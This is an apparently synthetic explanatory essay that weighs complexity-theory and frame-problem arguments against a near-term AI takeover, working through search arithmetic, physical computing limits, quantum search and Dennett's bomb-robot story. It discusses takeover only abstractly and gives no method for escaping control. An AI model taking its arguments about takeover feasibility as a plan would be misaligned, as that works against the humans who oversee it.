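# Limits of Computing Power, the Relevance Problem and the Case Against a Near-Term Machine Takeover

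## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Computer scientists, philosophers and forecasters disagree about whether one could happen and how soon. Doubters have many different reasons, and some draw on computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much work a computer must do to solve a problem. They argue that useful reasoning means finding good combinations of facts and actions, and that there are far too many combinations for any computer to check them all. A related argument from philosophy is that in an open-ended world even a complete search would not help, because the search would not identify which facts matter.

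The complaint about combinations goes back at least to 1973, when James Lighthill made it against AI research in a report to a British funding council. In the 2010s, the technologist Ramez Naam, the AI researcher Toby Walsh and Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google, were among those who used it to reassure readers about a "singularity", a runaway in which machines design ever better machines. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay published on the investment firm Pebblebed's website in the years after ChatGPT, applies the argument to newer systems. It argues that computational hardness is a better guide to what AI can do than "intelligence", which has no technical definition.

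### A robot that makes tea

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses the example of a robot that has to make a cup of tea. Suppose the robot has twenty possible actions at any moment (open this door, lift that object) and that making tea takes ten of them in the right order. Its search space is the set of all sequences it could try. The average number of options at each step, here twenty, is the branching factor, *b*. With *d* steps there are about $b^d$ sequences, in this case $20^{10}$, or some ten trillion. Exhaustive search, also called brute force, means trying every sequence until the right one turns up. At a million sequences a second, that would take about four months. With twelve actions instead of ten, it would take 130 years, and this kind of growth is called a combinatorial explosion.

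An engineer would instead give the robot rules such as "look for cups in cupboards before you look in the oven". A heuristic is a rule or estimate like this that directs a search to promising options, usually without guaranteeing the best answer. The cupboard rule saves a lot of time in most homes, but fails where the cups are in the oven.

Chess is a closed domain because its rules fix in advance which facts and moves can matter. A real kitchen is an open domain because no designer could list beforehand everything that may turn out to matter, such as a spoon in the cup or a visitor's request for coffee.

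The remaining terms come from complexity theory. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Putting the tea tins in alphabetical order is tractable. Finding the shortest route for the robot to fetch things from many rooms and come back is the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. This means that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem that fast.

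The qualification "all cases" is important because complexity theorists usually rate a problem by its worst case, the hardest input of a given size, which may be far harder than the inputs people meet in practice. The essayist Gwern Branwen points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that programs have solved travelling salesman problems with as many as 85,900 cities.

### The argument, premise by premise

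With these terms the argument can take the following form.

1. To act well in the world, an agent must search among combinations of facts and actions for those that serve its goals.
2. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts and steps.
3. Compute, the amount of calculation available, does not keep up with this growth.
4. So machines cannot reason usefully at the scale of the real world.
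5. A machine would have to reason at that scale to take control from humans.
6. So a near-term takeover is not a danger.

Writers seldom lay out the argument this way, and they tend to leave the fifth step unstated. Branwen's reconstruction, which draws on Naam, has eight steps and a different emphasis. In that version, most of the tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Solving them brings slightly larger rewards, which have small long-term effects even when added up across all AIs. Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but rejects most of them.

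In the six-step version, the arithmetic of exponential growth is beyond dispute for exhaustive search, but the weak point is the word "search". Acting well plausibly requires search if the word includes search guided by good heuristics, or even the half-conscious weighing of options that people do. The argument, however, counts the combinations that exhaustive search would have to go through. A defender therefore needs to show that guided search also becomes hopeless on the problems that matter in practice.

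Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, comes close to addressing this. Walsh starts with the strong claim that even exponential improvement in computers cannot overcome computational complexity, then grants that much of the theory concerns worst cases and that much of AI consists of heuristics for getting round them. This leaves the narrower claim that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence could not solve some classes of problems well, or even approximately. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, responds to Walsh's most extreme case, the undecidable problems, which no program can answer correctly for every input. Yampolskiy argues that a system does not have to solve those to count as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

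The premises also apply to people. A person making tea faces the same combinations as the robot and has a brain that cannot run through ten trillion plans either, yet still makes the tea. If the argument ruled out useful reasoning by computers, it would seem to rule it out for people too. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, similarly argues that the limits complexity theorists suspect would plausibly apply to brains as well as computers, and that robots trying to defeat humanity would only need better heuristics than ours. A defender's natural reply is that people do not search at all, or not in the way computers do, because they can somehow see what matters, but this is a different argument.

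### Cost and criterion

Writers often treat two separate claims as one. The first is that search would take too long, and the second is that a machine would have no way to tell what counts as relevant, however fast it ran.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a computational and an epistemological side of what philosophers call the frame problem. Both arise when a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and has to update its picture of the world. The computational difficulty is that if the robot has anything like human knowledge, its database is enormous, and checking every entry each time a motor turns looks intractable. The epistemological difficulty would remain even if the check took no time. Removing the cup has countless consequences, and which of them matter depends on the job. A robot making tea needs to know that the cup can now receive tea, while a robot cleaning the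 cupboard needs to know about the patch of shelf that the cup was covering.

More computing power could answer only the claim that listing every consequence takes too much computation. An infinitely fast processor would instantly list every consequence of moving the cup, including the bare shelf and the change in the cup's distance from the moon, but something would still have to pick out the relevant ones.

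In a closed domain, a fast enough computer could also pick out the relevant facts. A chess program that could play out every possible game would discover whether the position of a particular pawn mattered by checking whether a different position changed the result. It could do so because the rules list every fact about the board and define winning. In the kitchen, however, the robot's database may have no entry for the visitor's milk allergy, and no program has a complete test for "a nice cup of tea, made without upsetting anyone". Exhaustive search needs a defined set of possibilities and a way to recognise success, and a faster processor provides neither.

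A good answer to the criterion claim would also greatly weaken the cost claim, because a robot that could pick out the few facts relevant to its task would have far fewer combinations to go through. Evidence that a machine can find what is relevant therefore bears on both claims, while figures about chips and data centres bear only on the cost claim.

### What "intractable" means while P versus NP is open

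The claim about computing resources depends on what "intractable" means. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NP are outside P, but nobody has proved it, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column described the question as still open on December 3, 2026. Calling an NP-hard problem intractable therefore means that nobody has found a polynomial-time method for all its cases, and that most theorists believe none exists.

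In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy because it contains only 44,850 pairs, but no known method of finding one is significantly faster than trying all the groups. In a network of three billion people, the number of possible groups of 300 has more than 2,200 digits. The search still counts as tractable in theory if the group size stays at 300, because the work then grows as a fixed power (the 300th) of the number of users. It becomes NP-hard when the group size is allowed to grow with the network.

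Whether P equals NP may therefore not determine which problems computers can handle in practice. Fortnow notes that P might equal NP, but through an algorithm too slow to use. It is also possible that P and NP differ and existing software still handles the problems people care about.

Two results from the autumn of 2026 show how little a theorem can change in practice. The first concerns 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true or false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Since 1999 many theorists had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every method for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant *c* above zero. In October OpenAI and Anthropic released AI-written proofs that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running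 time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. So it is no longer safe to say that all NP-hard problems require fully exponential time.

Yet OpenAI's algorithm has not made anyone's software faster. Stefan Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates from OpenAI's paper that the better version of the algorithm yields savings only from $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer's memory could hold an input that large, and below that size the algorithm is an exhaustive search. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the method also brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, where the best algorithms still take roughly $2^n$ time.

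The second result, which points the other way, is that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Both companies proved it in November. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, a sum like the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. According to Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of the matrix's size. This hardness is proved, but only for a restricted kind of computation, and P versus NP remains open.

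Fortnow is less gloomy about everyday computing than the theory might suggest. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow treats a proof that a problem is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP) as a reason to try other approaches, since current tools solve or closely approximate many practical cases. A well-known cartoon in a 1979 textbook had presented such a proof as a reason to give up. In *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (September 2026), Fortnow advised a student who wanted to meet an unsolvable case to go looking for one. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) asked what anyone could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they could not already do by other means. Codebreaking is an exception because cryptographers choose problems whose typical cases are hard, so an AI system trying to read encrypted messages by calculation alone would face the kind of barrier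 that the cost claim describes.

### Norvig's moderate version

Norvig (2015) gives perhaps the fairest short statement of the claim about limited computing power in *Ask Not Can Machines Think*, an answer to a question that the website Edge put to a large group of thinkers. Norvig objects to treating intelligence as a single superpower, and argues that complexity theory shows a wide class of problems can't be solved with the available computing power, however clever the solver. Intelligence does help with many other problems, and Norvig would welcome a computer for tasks such as predicting the motions of a billion stars.

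This claim is modest and, with the caveat about P versus NP, hard to dispute, but it does not settle which class the problem of gaining power belongs to. Norvig comes nearest to that question when describing an hour spent on news from the Middle East without finding a solution. Norvig is fairly sure that a mind running a thousand times faster would have found none either. The guess is reasonable, since such a mind would have had the equivalent of only six weeks of thought, but it has little to do with complexity theory. Peace in the Middle East is hard because the parties want incompatible things and do not trust each other, and no one has shown that it is hard in the way that 3-SAT is.

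### Impossible, not soon, or possible but weak

Someone who accepts all of this could still conclude that machines capable of a takeover are impossible, that they will not arrive soon, or that very intelligent machines are possible but would be too weak to take over. Each conclusion needs different evidence. The first needs a proof that covers every method, including those nobody has thought of. The second is a forecast, which depends on rates of progress and can go out of date. The third depends on how much real-world advantage extra intelligence gives.

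Authors shift between these claims. In the passages that Branwen quotes, Naam first makes a claim about timing, that a singularity is "not on the immediate horizon". He then says that a sudden runaway is "almost certainly wrong" because most real problems do not scale linearly, a claim that involves no date. A follow-up post by Naam supports a different claim again, using a reader's model in which a designer of intelligence 1 can build a machine of intelligence 2, and difficulty rises with the square of the level. If a machine's ability to do AI research is proportional to its intelligence, the successive levels are 2, 2.83, 3.36 and so on, approaching 4, so there is no runaway, at least as long as nobody adds hardware from outside. But a machine four times as good at AI research as its original designers would still be capable, and the model does not cover what it could do to them.

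In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) finds the barriers to self-improvement through better algorithms prohibitively high and suggests that, if such barriers are predictably high, one can dismiss an intelligence explosion as negligibly likely. Benthall later calls the argument "not a decisive" one, but still strong enough that people worried about AI should turn their attention elsewhere. The later position is more defensible, but it is a recommendation about priorities, so it needs some estimate of how bad an intelligence explosion would be.

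The weak-machine conclusion is partly reasonable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) observes that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that progress might stall well short of that, at the limits of silicon chips or of neural networks, or because of some flaw in the AI that began the process. But the existence of a limit does not show whether it lies above or below the level at which a machine could overpower people, which is what matters for takeover. Complexity theory alone cannot support a claim about the near term either. Its theorems describe how work grows with the size of a problem, and deriving a date from them also requires facts about which problems a takeover would involve, how good the available heuristics are and how much compute there is.

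## How fast exhaustive search grows, and what faster computers buy

How fast a search grows depends on what it has to combine. A sequence of *d* choices, each with *b* options, gives $b^d$ paths, as with the tea robot's plans. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on an average turn, so a game of eighty turns, forty for each side, could go in about $35^{80}$ ways, or $3 \times 10^{123}$. *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (Bremermann, 1962) cites a similar figure, $10^{120}$, from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Many sequences lead to the same position, so a program can save work by remembering positions, but the search still grows steeply. Programmers had solved all chess endings with up to six pieces by 2005, and adding a seventh took several more years.

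Logicians can use a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false, to find out whether a set of statements could all be true together. Each new statement doubles the number of rows. The table for "the kettle is full", "the kettle is on" and "the water is hot" has $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ rows, and the table for *n* statements has $2^n$. A set of *n* things also has $2^n$ subsets, because each thing is either in a subset or out of it, so a robot with *n* facts in its database has $2^n$ possible selections of facts to take into account.

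The number of orderings grows faster still. A driver with ten parcels to deliver has ten choices for the first stop, nine for the second and so on, which makes $10 \times 9 \times \dots \times 1$, or 3,628,800 routes. This product is written 10!, and *n* stops have *n*! orderings. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, uses this formula to argue that no computer could find the shortest route through 50 cities in our lifetime. That is true of a computer that tries every route, since 50! is about $3 \times 10^{64}$. But a better method, known since the 1960s, also guarantees the shortest route. For each set of cities and each possible last city, it keeps only the shortest way of visiting them, because the order of the earlier cities doesn't affect the rest of the trip. The work then grows roughly as $2^n$ instead of *n*!. For 50 cities it takes about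 $3 \times 10^{18}$ steps, which a large computer can manage if it has an enormous memory. Programs that discard bad routes early do much better, as the 85,900-city solution shows.

### What a faster computer adds

Suppose a computer has just enough time to search *d* steps ahead, so that it can check $b^d$ paths. A computer that is *k* times faster can check $k \times b^d$ paths in the same time. If it reaches depth $d'$, then

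$$b^{d'} = k \times b^d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d' = d + \frac{\log k}{\log b}.$$

The speed-up multiplies the number of paths a computer can search but only adds to the depth it can reach. With *b* = 35, as in chess, a thousandfold increase in compute adds about 1.9 turns. The tea robot, with *b* = 20, gains about 2.3 actions. A truth table has *b* = 2, so the same increase adds about ten variables. The driver with 50 stops can add only one more, because adding two would multiply the number of routes by $51 \times 52 = 2{,}652$.

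In *Moore or Less*, a Mind Matters article about AI, the engineer Robert J. Marks argues that faster computers extend exhaustive search very little. He imagines a computer that can search every combination of 100,000 bits in a year. Doubling its speed lets it search 100,001 bits in the same time, and doubling it forty times, which makes it about a trillion times faster, lets it search 100,040. No computer could finish even the first of these searches, but the arithmetic is right for exhaustive search of any size.

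Marks wrongly extends the argument to deep learning, the method behind most current AI, in which a program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network performs well on examples. The program calculates which small changes to all the numbers would reduce the network's errors, makes those changes and repeats. An exhaustive search would instead have to try every setting of the numbers, and 100,000 bits have about $10^{30{,}103}$ settings. A trillion times more compute can therefore train a vastly larger network, whereas it would extend an exhaustive search by only about forty bits.

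By the same formula, the benefit of faster hardware depends heavily on the branching factor, and therefore on the search method. If a heuristic could reduce the number of options worth considering from 35 to an average of 1.5, a thousandfold increase in compute would add 17 steps instead of 1.9.

### Testing a million facts

The same arithmetic applies to the relevance problem. Suppose a robot has a million facts in its database and a quick test that shows whether a fact, or a group of facts, makes a difference to its task. This assumes away the criterion claim, since the robot may have no such test, but it lets us calculate how much computation the search would take.

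At a billion tests a second, a computer can test a million facts one at a time in a thousandth of a second. Testing all 500 billion or so pairs takes eight minutes. Testing the roughly $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ triples would take five years, or two days with a thousand such computers. But if any number of facts may matter together, the robot has to test every subset, and a database of only 1,000 facts has about $10^{301}$ subsets.

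The obstacle is therefore the number of combinations the robot has to consider, not the amount of information. A robot can manage a million facts if it only has to consider them in groups of up to three, but it has no hope of considering every combination of even a thousand. As with the groups of Facebook friends, the work stays tractable in theory only if the group size is fixed.

Much then depends on whether real-world facts matter together in large, unpredictable groups. Bremermann gives a small example of two changes that help only when made together. Two switches are both off, and the result is worth ½. Turning on either switch alone lowers the value to 0, but turning on both raises it to 1. A search that changes one switch at a time and keeps only improvements will never leave ½. Bremermann points out that with *n* switches, a search may have to change any number of them at once, and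 that the number of combinations is greatest for groups of about half the switches. If everyday life were full of such cases, the claim about how much computing is required would be very strong.

Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, gives a reason to think that it is not. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people cannot reason by attaching probabilities to all their beliefs, because updating *n* beliefs on new evidence would take about $2^n$ additions. Millgram replies that most beliefs have no direct bearing on most others. His beliefs about the corner grocery affect his beliefs about East Asian politics only through his belief that the newspaper he buys there is a real copy of *The New York Times*. Once the probability of that belief is fixed, he can ignore everything else about the shop.

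A Bayesian network is a diagram that uses this fact. It links each statement only to those it directly depends on, and each statement has a small table of probabilities. If none of 1,000 true-or-false statements depends directly on more than three others, the tables need at most 8,000 probabilities, while a single table of every combination would need $2^{1000}$. Millgram adds that if the network is shaped like a tree, a computer can update it in time proportional to its longest path.

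This answer has limits. Millgram accepts that Harman would be right if every belief bore directly on all the others, and updating a Bayesian network of arbitrary shape is NP-hard. Somebody or something also has to draw the right connections, which is a large part of the relevance problem. But Harman assumed in his calculation that there were no useful connections to draw, and most knowledge is not organised that way.

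### Checking beliefs for consistency

The best-known calculation of this kind is in the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's book *Minimal Rationality* (1986). He asked how many beliefs an ideal computer could check for consistency with a truth table. The beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes them all true. The computer checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, and it runs for twenty billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe. It still could not finish checking 138 logically independent beliefs.

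Light crosses a proton in a few trillionths of a trillionth of a second, so the computer gets through about $2 \times 10^{41}$ rows, fewer than the $3.5 \times 10^{41}$ required for 138 beliefs. The result hardly depends on the details. Using astronomers' current estimate of 13.8 billion years for the age of the universe lowers the limit by about half a belief.

In *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies*, the psychologists Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto consider a more ordinary computer. At a millionth of a second per row, a truth table for 100 statements would take more than 40 quadrillion years. They suggest that people cope with far more than 100 beliefs by keeping them in separate sets, so that nobody compares their beliefs about Walt Whitman with their beliefs about golf.

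A truth table for 140 beliefs has about $1.4 \times 10^{42}$ rows. Dividing the beliefs into fourteen sets of ten, each with its own table, cuts the total to 14,336 rows, but these tables can't reveal a contradiction between beliefs in different sets.

Cherniak's number applies to checking consistency with truth tables, not to every method. Modern consistency-checking programs skip whole blocks of rows as soon as part of an assignment fails, and they often handle thousands of variables. They aren't guaranteed to succeed on the worst cases, but a person's beliefs are unlikely to be one.

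### Physical ceilings

Millgram calls a problem "hard in principle" if a bigger and faster computer would not help, even one as big as the known universe that ran from the Big Bang to the end of time. Physicists and mathematicians have tried to calculate how much such computers could do.

Bremermann's limit starts from the fact that a computer has to represent information physically, for instance by different levels of energy. Einstein's equation $E = mc^2$ gives the most energy that a mass *m* can supply. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle implies that the faster the computer measures energy, the further apart two levels must be for it to distinguish them. Dividing the total energy by the smallest distinguishable difference gives a maximum of $mc^2/h$ bits per second, where *h* is Planck's constant. Wikipedia's *Bremermann's limit* gives this as about $1.36 \times 10^{50}$ bits per second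 per kilogram. Bremermann rounded it up to $2 \times 10^{47}$ per gram.

Bremermann's limit rests on the very generous assumptions that the computer turns its entire mass, including its power supply, into signals and needs no spare capacity for measuring them or correcting errors. He called the limit a conjecture because his argument did not cover every complication. Under these assumptions, a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for ten billion years (his upper estimate of the Earth's age), could process no more than about $10^{93}$ bits. That is roughly $2^{309}$, enough to complete a truth table for about 309 variables at one bit per row.

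Bremermann's own example falls slightly short of the limit he says it exceeds. It involves 300 variables, which have about $10^{90}$ combinations, and the Earth-sized computer would finish the task in some fifty million years. Nine more variables would be enough to reach the limit, so the error makes little difference to the argument.

In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a similar limit for an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He used a theorem that relates a system's energy to how quickly it can pass from one distinct state to another, and found a maximum of about $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second. To reach that speed, the laptop would have to convert all its matter into energy, and its contents would be at hundreds of millions of degrees. Lloyd's limit is four times Bremermann's, which is enough to check a truth table with two more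 variables in the same time.

The table below shows roughly how large a problem each computer could solve by exhaustive search if every check took only one operation or one bit. The first row describes an imaginary supercomputer that makes $10^{18}$ checks a second.

| Computer | Total checks | True-false variables | Turns of chess | Delivery stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer, one year | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 85 | 17 | 25 |
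| Cherniak's computer, 20 billion years | $2 \times 10^{41}$ | 137 | 27 | 36 |
| Lloyd's laptop, one year | $2 \times 10^{58}$ | 193 | 38 | 46 |
| Bremermann's Earth-sized computer, 10 billion years | $10^{93}$ | 309 | 60 | 66 |

The last computer makes about $3 \times 10^{67}$ times as many checks as the first, but it looks less than four times as far ahead in chess.

Energy sets another limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. If a computer erased just one bit for each row of a truth table, at this minimum, the world's energy use for a year, about $6 \times 10^{20}$ joules, would be enough for about 137 variables, and the Sun's output for a year would be enough for about 181. Landauer's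 bound is less absolute than the limits on speed, because it applies only to erasure, and a computer could in principle avoid most erasure by running its steps reversibly. Ordinary computers, however, erase bits all the time and use far more energy than the minimum.

Bremermann concluded that "sheer speed" would not overcome the difficulties of the day in pattern recognition and theorem proving, and that researchers needed refinements and tricks, including a theory of heuristics. For problems of this kind, Bremermann wrote in 1962, "present day computers are about as fast as they ever will be". Bremermann did not conclude that machines could never solve hard problems. Both fields have since advanced enormously, through better methods that used much faster computers. This progress fits Bremermann's view well, but fits poorly with the claim that the limits on exhaustive search are limits on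 what machines can do.

### Quantum search

A quantum computer would reduce the number of steps in a search but would not change the kind of growth. In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found a quantum method that searches *N* possibilities in about $\sqrt{N}$ steps, if the computer can recognise a solution when it tests one. Searching the tea robot's ten trillion plans would take about three million steps. If the quantum computer could do a million steps a second, the search would last about three seconds instead of four months.

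But the square root of $20^{20}$ is $20^{10}$, so a plan with twenty actions would again take four months. Grover's method doubles the length of plan, or the number of variables, that a search can cover in a given number of steps. Searching all the subsets of 1,000 facts would still take more than $10^{150}$ steps. Other researchers have proved that no quantum method can do substantially better if it can only test possibilities. A faster quantum method has to exploit some structure in the problem, as ordinary computers often do to gain speed.

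### The same limits for brains

All of these limits apply to people too. Bremermann stated that the limit on processing covers living systems as well as artificial ones. Estimates of the brain's computing rate vary widely, but if it performs $10^{15}$ operations a second and each one checks a row of a truth table, a person could complete the table for about 81 statements in eighty years.

People do not come close to that in practice. Johnson-Laird and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants had to decide whether three statements about a chair could all be true. The statements were only about whether it was saleable, elegant and stable, so a truth table would have had eight rows. Participants answered correctly 97% of the time when the first possibility they thought of fitted all the statements, but only 39% of the time when they had to reject it and look for another. Johnson-Laird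 and colleagues take this as evidence that people imagine one possibility at a time rather than listing them all.

There is also evidence that people never compare all their beliefs with one another. Cherniak (1983) describes human belief as a patchwork of fairly independent parts. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, argue that people store beliefs in separate fragments, usually revise only one fragment at a time and can hold contradictory beliefs in different ones. One of their examples is the philosopher David Lewis, who admitted he had held inconsistent beliefs about the directions of the streets and the railway in Princeton.

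Evolution did not search exhaustively either. Bremermann estimated that even if humans had only 10,000 genes, each with two forms, there would be about $10^{3000}$ combinations, far too many to go through by trial and error. Evolution still produced humans, who can plan and prove theorems, so a process can achieve a great deal while examining almost none of the possibilities.

In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, on the website of the investment firm Sequoia, the physicist Dan Roberts calculates that about $10^{37}$ AI chips would collapse into a black hole if someone put them together, so unlimited computation is impossible. But people reason and do science without any of these chips, and Roberts finds it unclear whether a physical limit on the size of computers will limit AI. The limit does count against fears of a machine that could do literally anything.

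The amount of computation that exhaustive search requires therefore cannot by itself distinguish machines from people. A defender of the argument has to identify some way to avoid exhaustive search that is available to people but not to machines.

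## Why exhaustive search cannot tell what is relevant

A sense of relevance is the ability that people most often claim for themselves and deny to machines. People seem to notice what matters in a situation without first going through everything that doesn't, and many philosophers have doubted that a computer program could do the same. Their doubts grew out of the frame problem, a technical difficulty that the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969. The problem was how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged. Researchers have largely solved it, but philosophers now also use the name for the relevance problem, which is how to find the few facts that bear on a task without examining all the others.

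### Painting and moving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the original problem with two rules. After you paint an object, it has the colour you painted it, and after you move it, it is in the place you moved it to. Suppose a program with these rules plans to paint a red object blue and then move it from the house to the garden. The program can prove that the object will end up in the garden, but not that it will be blue. A conclusion follows logically only if it is true in every situation that fits the premises, and the two rules allow a situation in which the object turns green while it is being moved.

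The programmer can exclude such situations with frame axioms, which state what each action does not change. Two are enough here, one stating that moving an object does not change its colour and one stating that painting it does not change its position. But most actions do not change most properties, so *M* actions and *N* properties require almost *M* × *N* frame axioms. If a robot has 100 actions and keeps track of 1,000 properties, and each action changes three of them, the programmer has to write 300 rules about change and 99,700 frame axioms.

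This is much milder than a combinatorial explosion, and a computer can easily store 99,700 sentences. A worse difficulty is that many frame axioms have exceptions. For example, moving an object changes its colour if you move it into a pot of paint. The programmer wants to say that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary, which researchers call the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic can't express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

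In the 1980s researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel earlier conclusions. One of them is Raymond Reiter's default logic. As Gryz shows, a single default rule can do the work of all the frame axioms:

$$\frac{\text{Holds}(f, s) \; : \; \text{Holds}(f, \text{Result}(a, s))}{\text{Holds}(f, \text{Result}(a, s))}$$

The rule lets the program conclude that a fact *f* still holds after action *a* if *f* holds in situation *s* and nothing contradicts that conclusion.

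A program that assumes as little change as possible can still reach strange conclusions. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published an example known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits and fires it at Fred. Fred should die, but the logic also allows a story in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and Fred survives. Both stories break the same number of default assumptions, so a program that only minimises change cannot choose between them.

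Reiter later avoided this by writing one axiom for each property. A property holds after an action if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action does not make it false. Waiting is not one of the actions that unload a gun, so a loaded gun stays loaded. The robot above would need 1,000 axioms, as long as its programmer could list every action that might change each property.

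The Stanford Encyclopedia considers the technical problem more or less solved. Gryz is more doubtful, partly because there are still no thinking machines, but building one would take more than a compact way of stating what stays the same. Gryz's example of Hermann is a better reason for doubt. Hermann speaks Pennsylvania Dutch, a kind of German. Speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch tend to be born in Pennsylvania, while German speakers in general tend to be born outside the United States. In default logic, the two conclusions about Hermann's birthplace are equally good, although most people would see at once which generalisation to rely on. A rule that prefers the more specific description would settle this case, but not every case in which a program has to choose which facts to use.

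### Three robots and a bomb

The best-known illustration of the wider problem comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot named R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon and works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery out too. R1 pulls the wagon out before the bomb goes off, but the bomb is also on the wagon. R1 knows this, but has not inferred that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along.

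The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before it acts. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off as R1D1 is starting to prove that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels.

The third robot, R2D1, has a method for labelling implications as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers shout at it, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications and adding each irrelevant one to a list of things to ignore as soon as it finds it. This bomb goes off as well.

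R2D1 fails because it has to consider each implication to label it, and the label was supposed to save it that work. A faster processor would not be enough, because the implications never run out. For example, if the wheels turn more times than there are wheels, they also turn more times than the number of wheels minus one, minus two and so on. The designers cannot solve the problem by adding axioms about relevance either. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, who explains that every new axiom allows a deductive system to prove more theorems. An axiom about relevance would leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add others stating that they are irrelevant.

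Better information would not have saved the robots either. Dennett imagines an R1D1 that knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions. It knows that the wheels will make an audible noise with probability 0.7864, that no live elephants will be in the room with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. It needs the fact about the bomb, but that fact is buried among a huge number of others. Dennett compares such a robot to a walking encyclopedia that walks over a cliff despite knowing about cliffs and gravity. He says a robot should ignore most of what it knows and use a well-chosen part, "but not chosen by exhaustive consideration".

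The story counts against a particular way of reasoning more than against robots in general. R1D1 and R2D1 both reason forwards, from an action to all its consequences. A robot that reasoned backwards from its goal would look for what could destroy the battery, find the bomb in its records and check where the bomb would be after the move, without ever considering the walls. But it would still need to know what can make a battery safe or unsafe, and those conditions are hard to list. In Gryz's example, if the temperature outside were -100°C, the cold would freeze the bomb and pulling out the wagon would be safe. The temperature would then matter, though none of the robots had any reason to consider it.

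Dennett's story also gives R2D1 a labelling method that seems to work. R2D1's failure therefore illustrates the claim that search takes too long, but the story does not explain how anyone could write such a method for an open domain.

### Letting sleeping dogs lie

Most practical programs avoid R1D1's deductions by following what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, changing only the entries that they know an action affects. When the tea robot takes a cup from the cupboard, it updates the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard. It doesn't check its entries for the teapot, the date or the room temperature. The work depends on how much the action changes and hardly at all on how much the robot knows, so a large database is no reason to think that updating it is intractable.

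The strategy fails if there is a spoon in the cup. The spoon moves with the cup, but the program has no instruction to update the spoon's location. Dennett makes the same complaint about planning systems of the early 1970s. A system planning to carry a plate of turkey to the table would predict that the turkey stays in the kitchen unless someone had specified that the turkey moves with the plate.

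One repair is to record the spoon as being in the cup instead of at a particular position in the cupboard. That entry stays true when the cup moves, and the program can work out the spoon's position if needed. But the repair works only because a designer foresaw that a container's contents move with it. It would not help if the cup had been propping up a stack of plates. Dennett suspected that such patches would solve some problems but create others.

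To show how much depends on which properties the designer chooses, the philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When he switches off the fridge, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. Fodor asked what justifies a database that includes colour and position but leaves out fridgeons. Storage is not the difficulty, because a logician can describe the change to every particle in one line, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out.

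Gryz suggests that we leave out fridgeons because they have no bearing on anything we do. We also ignore the constantly changing positions of elementary particles, which are perfectly natural properties. This seems right, but it makes choosing properties another judgement of relevance. Designers can make that judgement for a robot whose tasks they know, but in an open domain they will sometimes leave out a property that turns out to matter.

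### Anything may bear on anything

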